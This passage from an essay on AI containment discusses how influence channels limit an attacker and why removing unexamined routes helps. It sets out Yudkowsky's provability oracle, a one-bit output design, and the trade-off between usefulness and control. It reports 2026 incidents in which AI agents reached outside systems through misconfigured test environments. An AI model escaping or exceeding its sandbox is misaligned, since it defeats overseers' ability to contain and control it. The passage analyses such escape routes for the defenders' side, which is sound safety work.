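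Yudkowsky accepts that an AI system could not isolate any controllable effect of the pebble. To use an influence, an attacker must be able to vary it, and the change must stand out from everything else acting on the target. Shannon's formula for channel capacity quantifies the second requirement. Over a bandwidth of a million hertz, a signal 10²⁰ times weaker than the noise could carry only about one bit every two million years. The target must also respond in a way that helps the attacker, which the Moon would not do even if the message arrived.

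Defenders can often calculate whether an influence they can identify and measure is large enough for an attacker to use, so a domain is not rich in a way that threatens them just because everything in it affects everything else. The remaining threat comes from influences they have not identified. The radio signals in Layzell's laboratory were easily strong enough to matter, and he would presumably have shielded the circuits if he had thought of it.

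### Removing routes

Defenders can reduce unidentified influences by removing the things that might carry them. If a device has 1,000 unexamined interactions with the outside world, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useful to an attacker, the chance that at least one is useful is 63 per cent. With ten such interactions, it is 1 per cent. The defender does not need to know which interactions are dangerous. Simple machines with few connections are therefore easier to defend than complicated ones, even when neither has a known flaw.

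Removing a known route helps only to the extent that the next best route is worse for the attacker. In Schneier's invented example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably to hire thugs to threaten the person. Similarly, if the engine company kept its design off every computer, the competitor's chance would fall from 24 to 10 per cent, the figure for the employee route. It would fall less if the paper copies were easy to steal.

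Defenders also have to make sure that a route they think they have removed is gone. Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems involved misconfigured test environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Where the path was already open, the agents did not have to defeat any isolation, so those cases are poor evidence of how well proper isolation would hold. They suggest, though, that an assumption can fail through human error, however intelligent the attacker is.

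### An oracle that answers yes or no

In Yudkowsky's working version, a defender removes almost every route around the barrier, leaving a theorem-proving machine that Yudkowsky calls a provability oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People give this one a mathematical statement, and it writes a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A separate checker, whose code the oracle has never seen, tests the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is not, and then destroys it. People see only that digit, at a fixed time, so the oracle cannot send a message by answering early or late.

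The oracle can't persuade anyone, because nobody reads what it writes. If the checker has no soundness bug, the oracle also can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can get a 0 for a provable statement by sending nonsense, so people can trust a 1 but not a 0. Over 20 questions there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers, and the oracle can alter a pattern only by turning 1s into 0s. A system that could write a page of 2,000 letters would have about 10²⁸³⁰ possible pages to choose from.

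Yudkowsky thinks this arrangement might contain a superintelligence but would do little good. Nobody has described a way to prevent a catastrophe using only the knowledge of which theorems have proofs. In his own field, most of the work is deciding what to prove. If people let the oracle suggest theorems as well, it would choose what they read and perhaps what they build, which would bring back many of the routes they had removed.

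He may underestimate how useful a single-digit answer can be. People could write a program themselves and ask the oracle whether it meets its specification. An answer of 1 could give them the kind of assurance that seL4 has, under the same kinds of assumptions, without the years of work that seL4's proof took.

A 0 would be much less helpful, because the programmers would not know where the mistake was, or even whether there was one. They would want the oracle to identify the faulty line, which takes about 13 more bits in a program of 10,000 lines. Then they would want a corrected version to run on their own machines, which might take thousands of bits. Each step saves them more work but gives the oracle more possible outputs to choose from.

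The same trade-off applies outside mathematics. A checker could confirm that a factory has a timetable that meets all its deadlines, but the manager needs the timetable itself. Companies have a strong reason to allow more outputs, because an AI system that writes their software and answers their letters is far more useful than one that only answers yes-or-no questions. Yudkowsky doubts that the world could agree to build only provability oracles, and a single developer who built something less restricted would reopen the routes that the others had closed.
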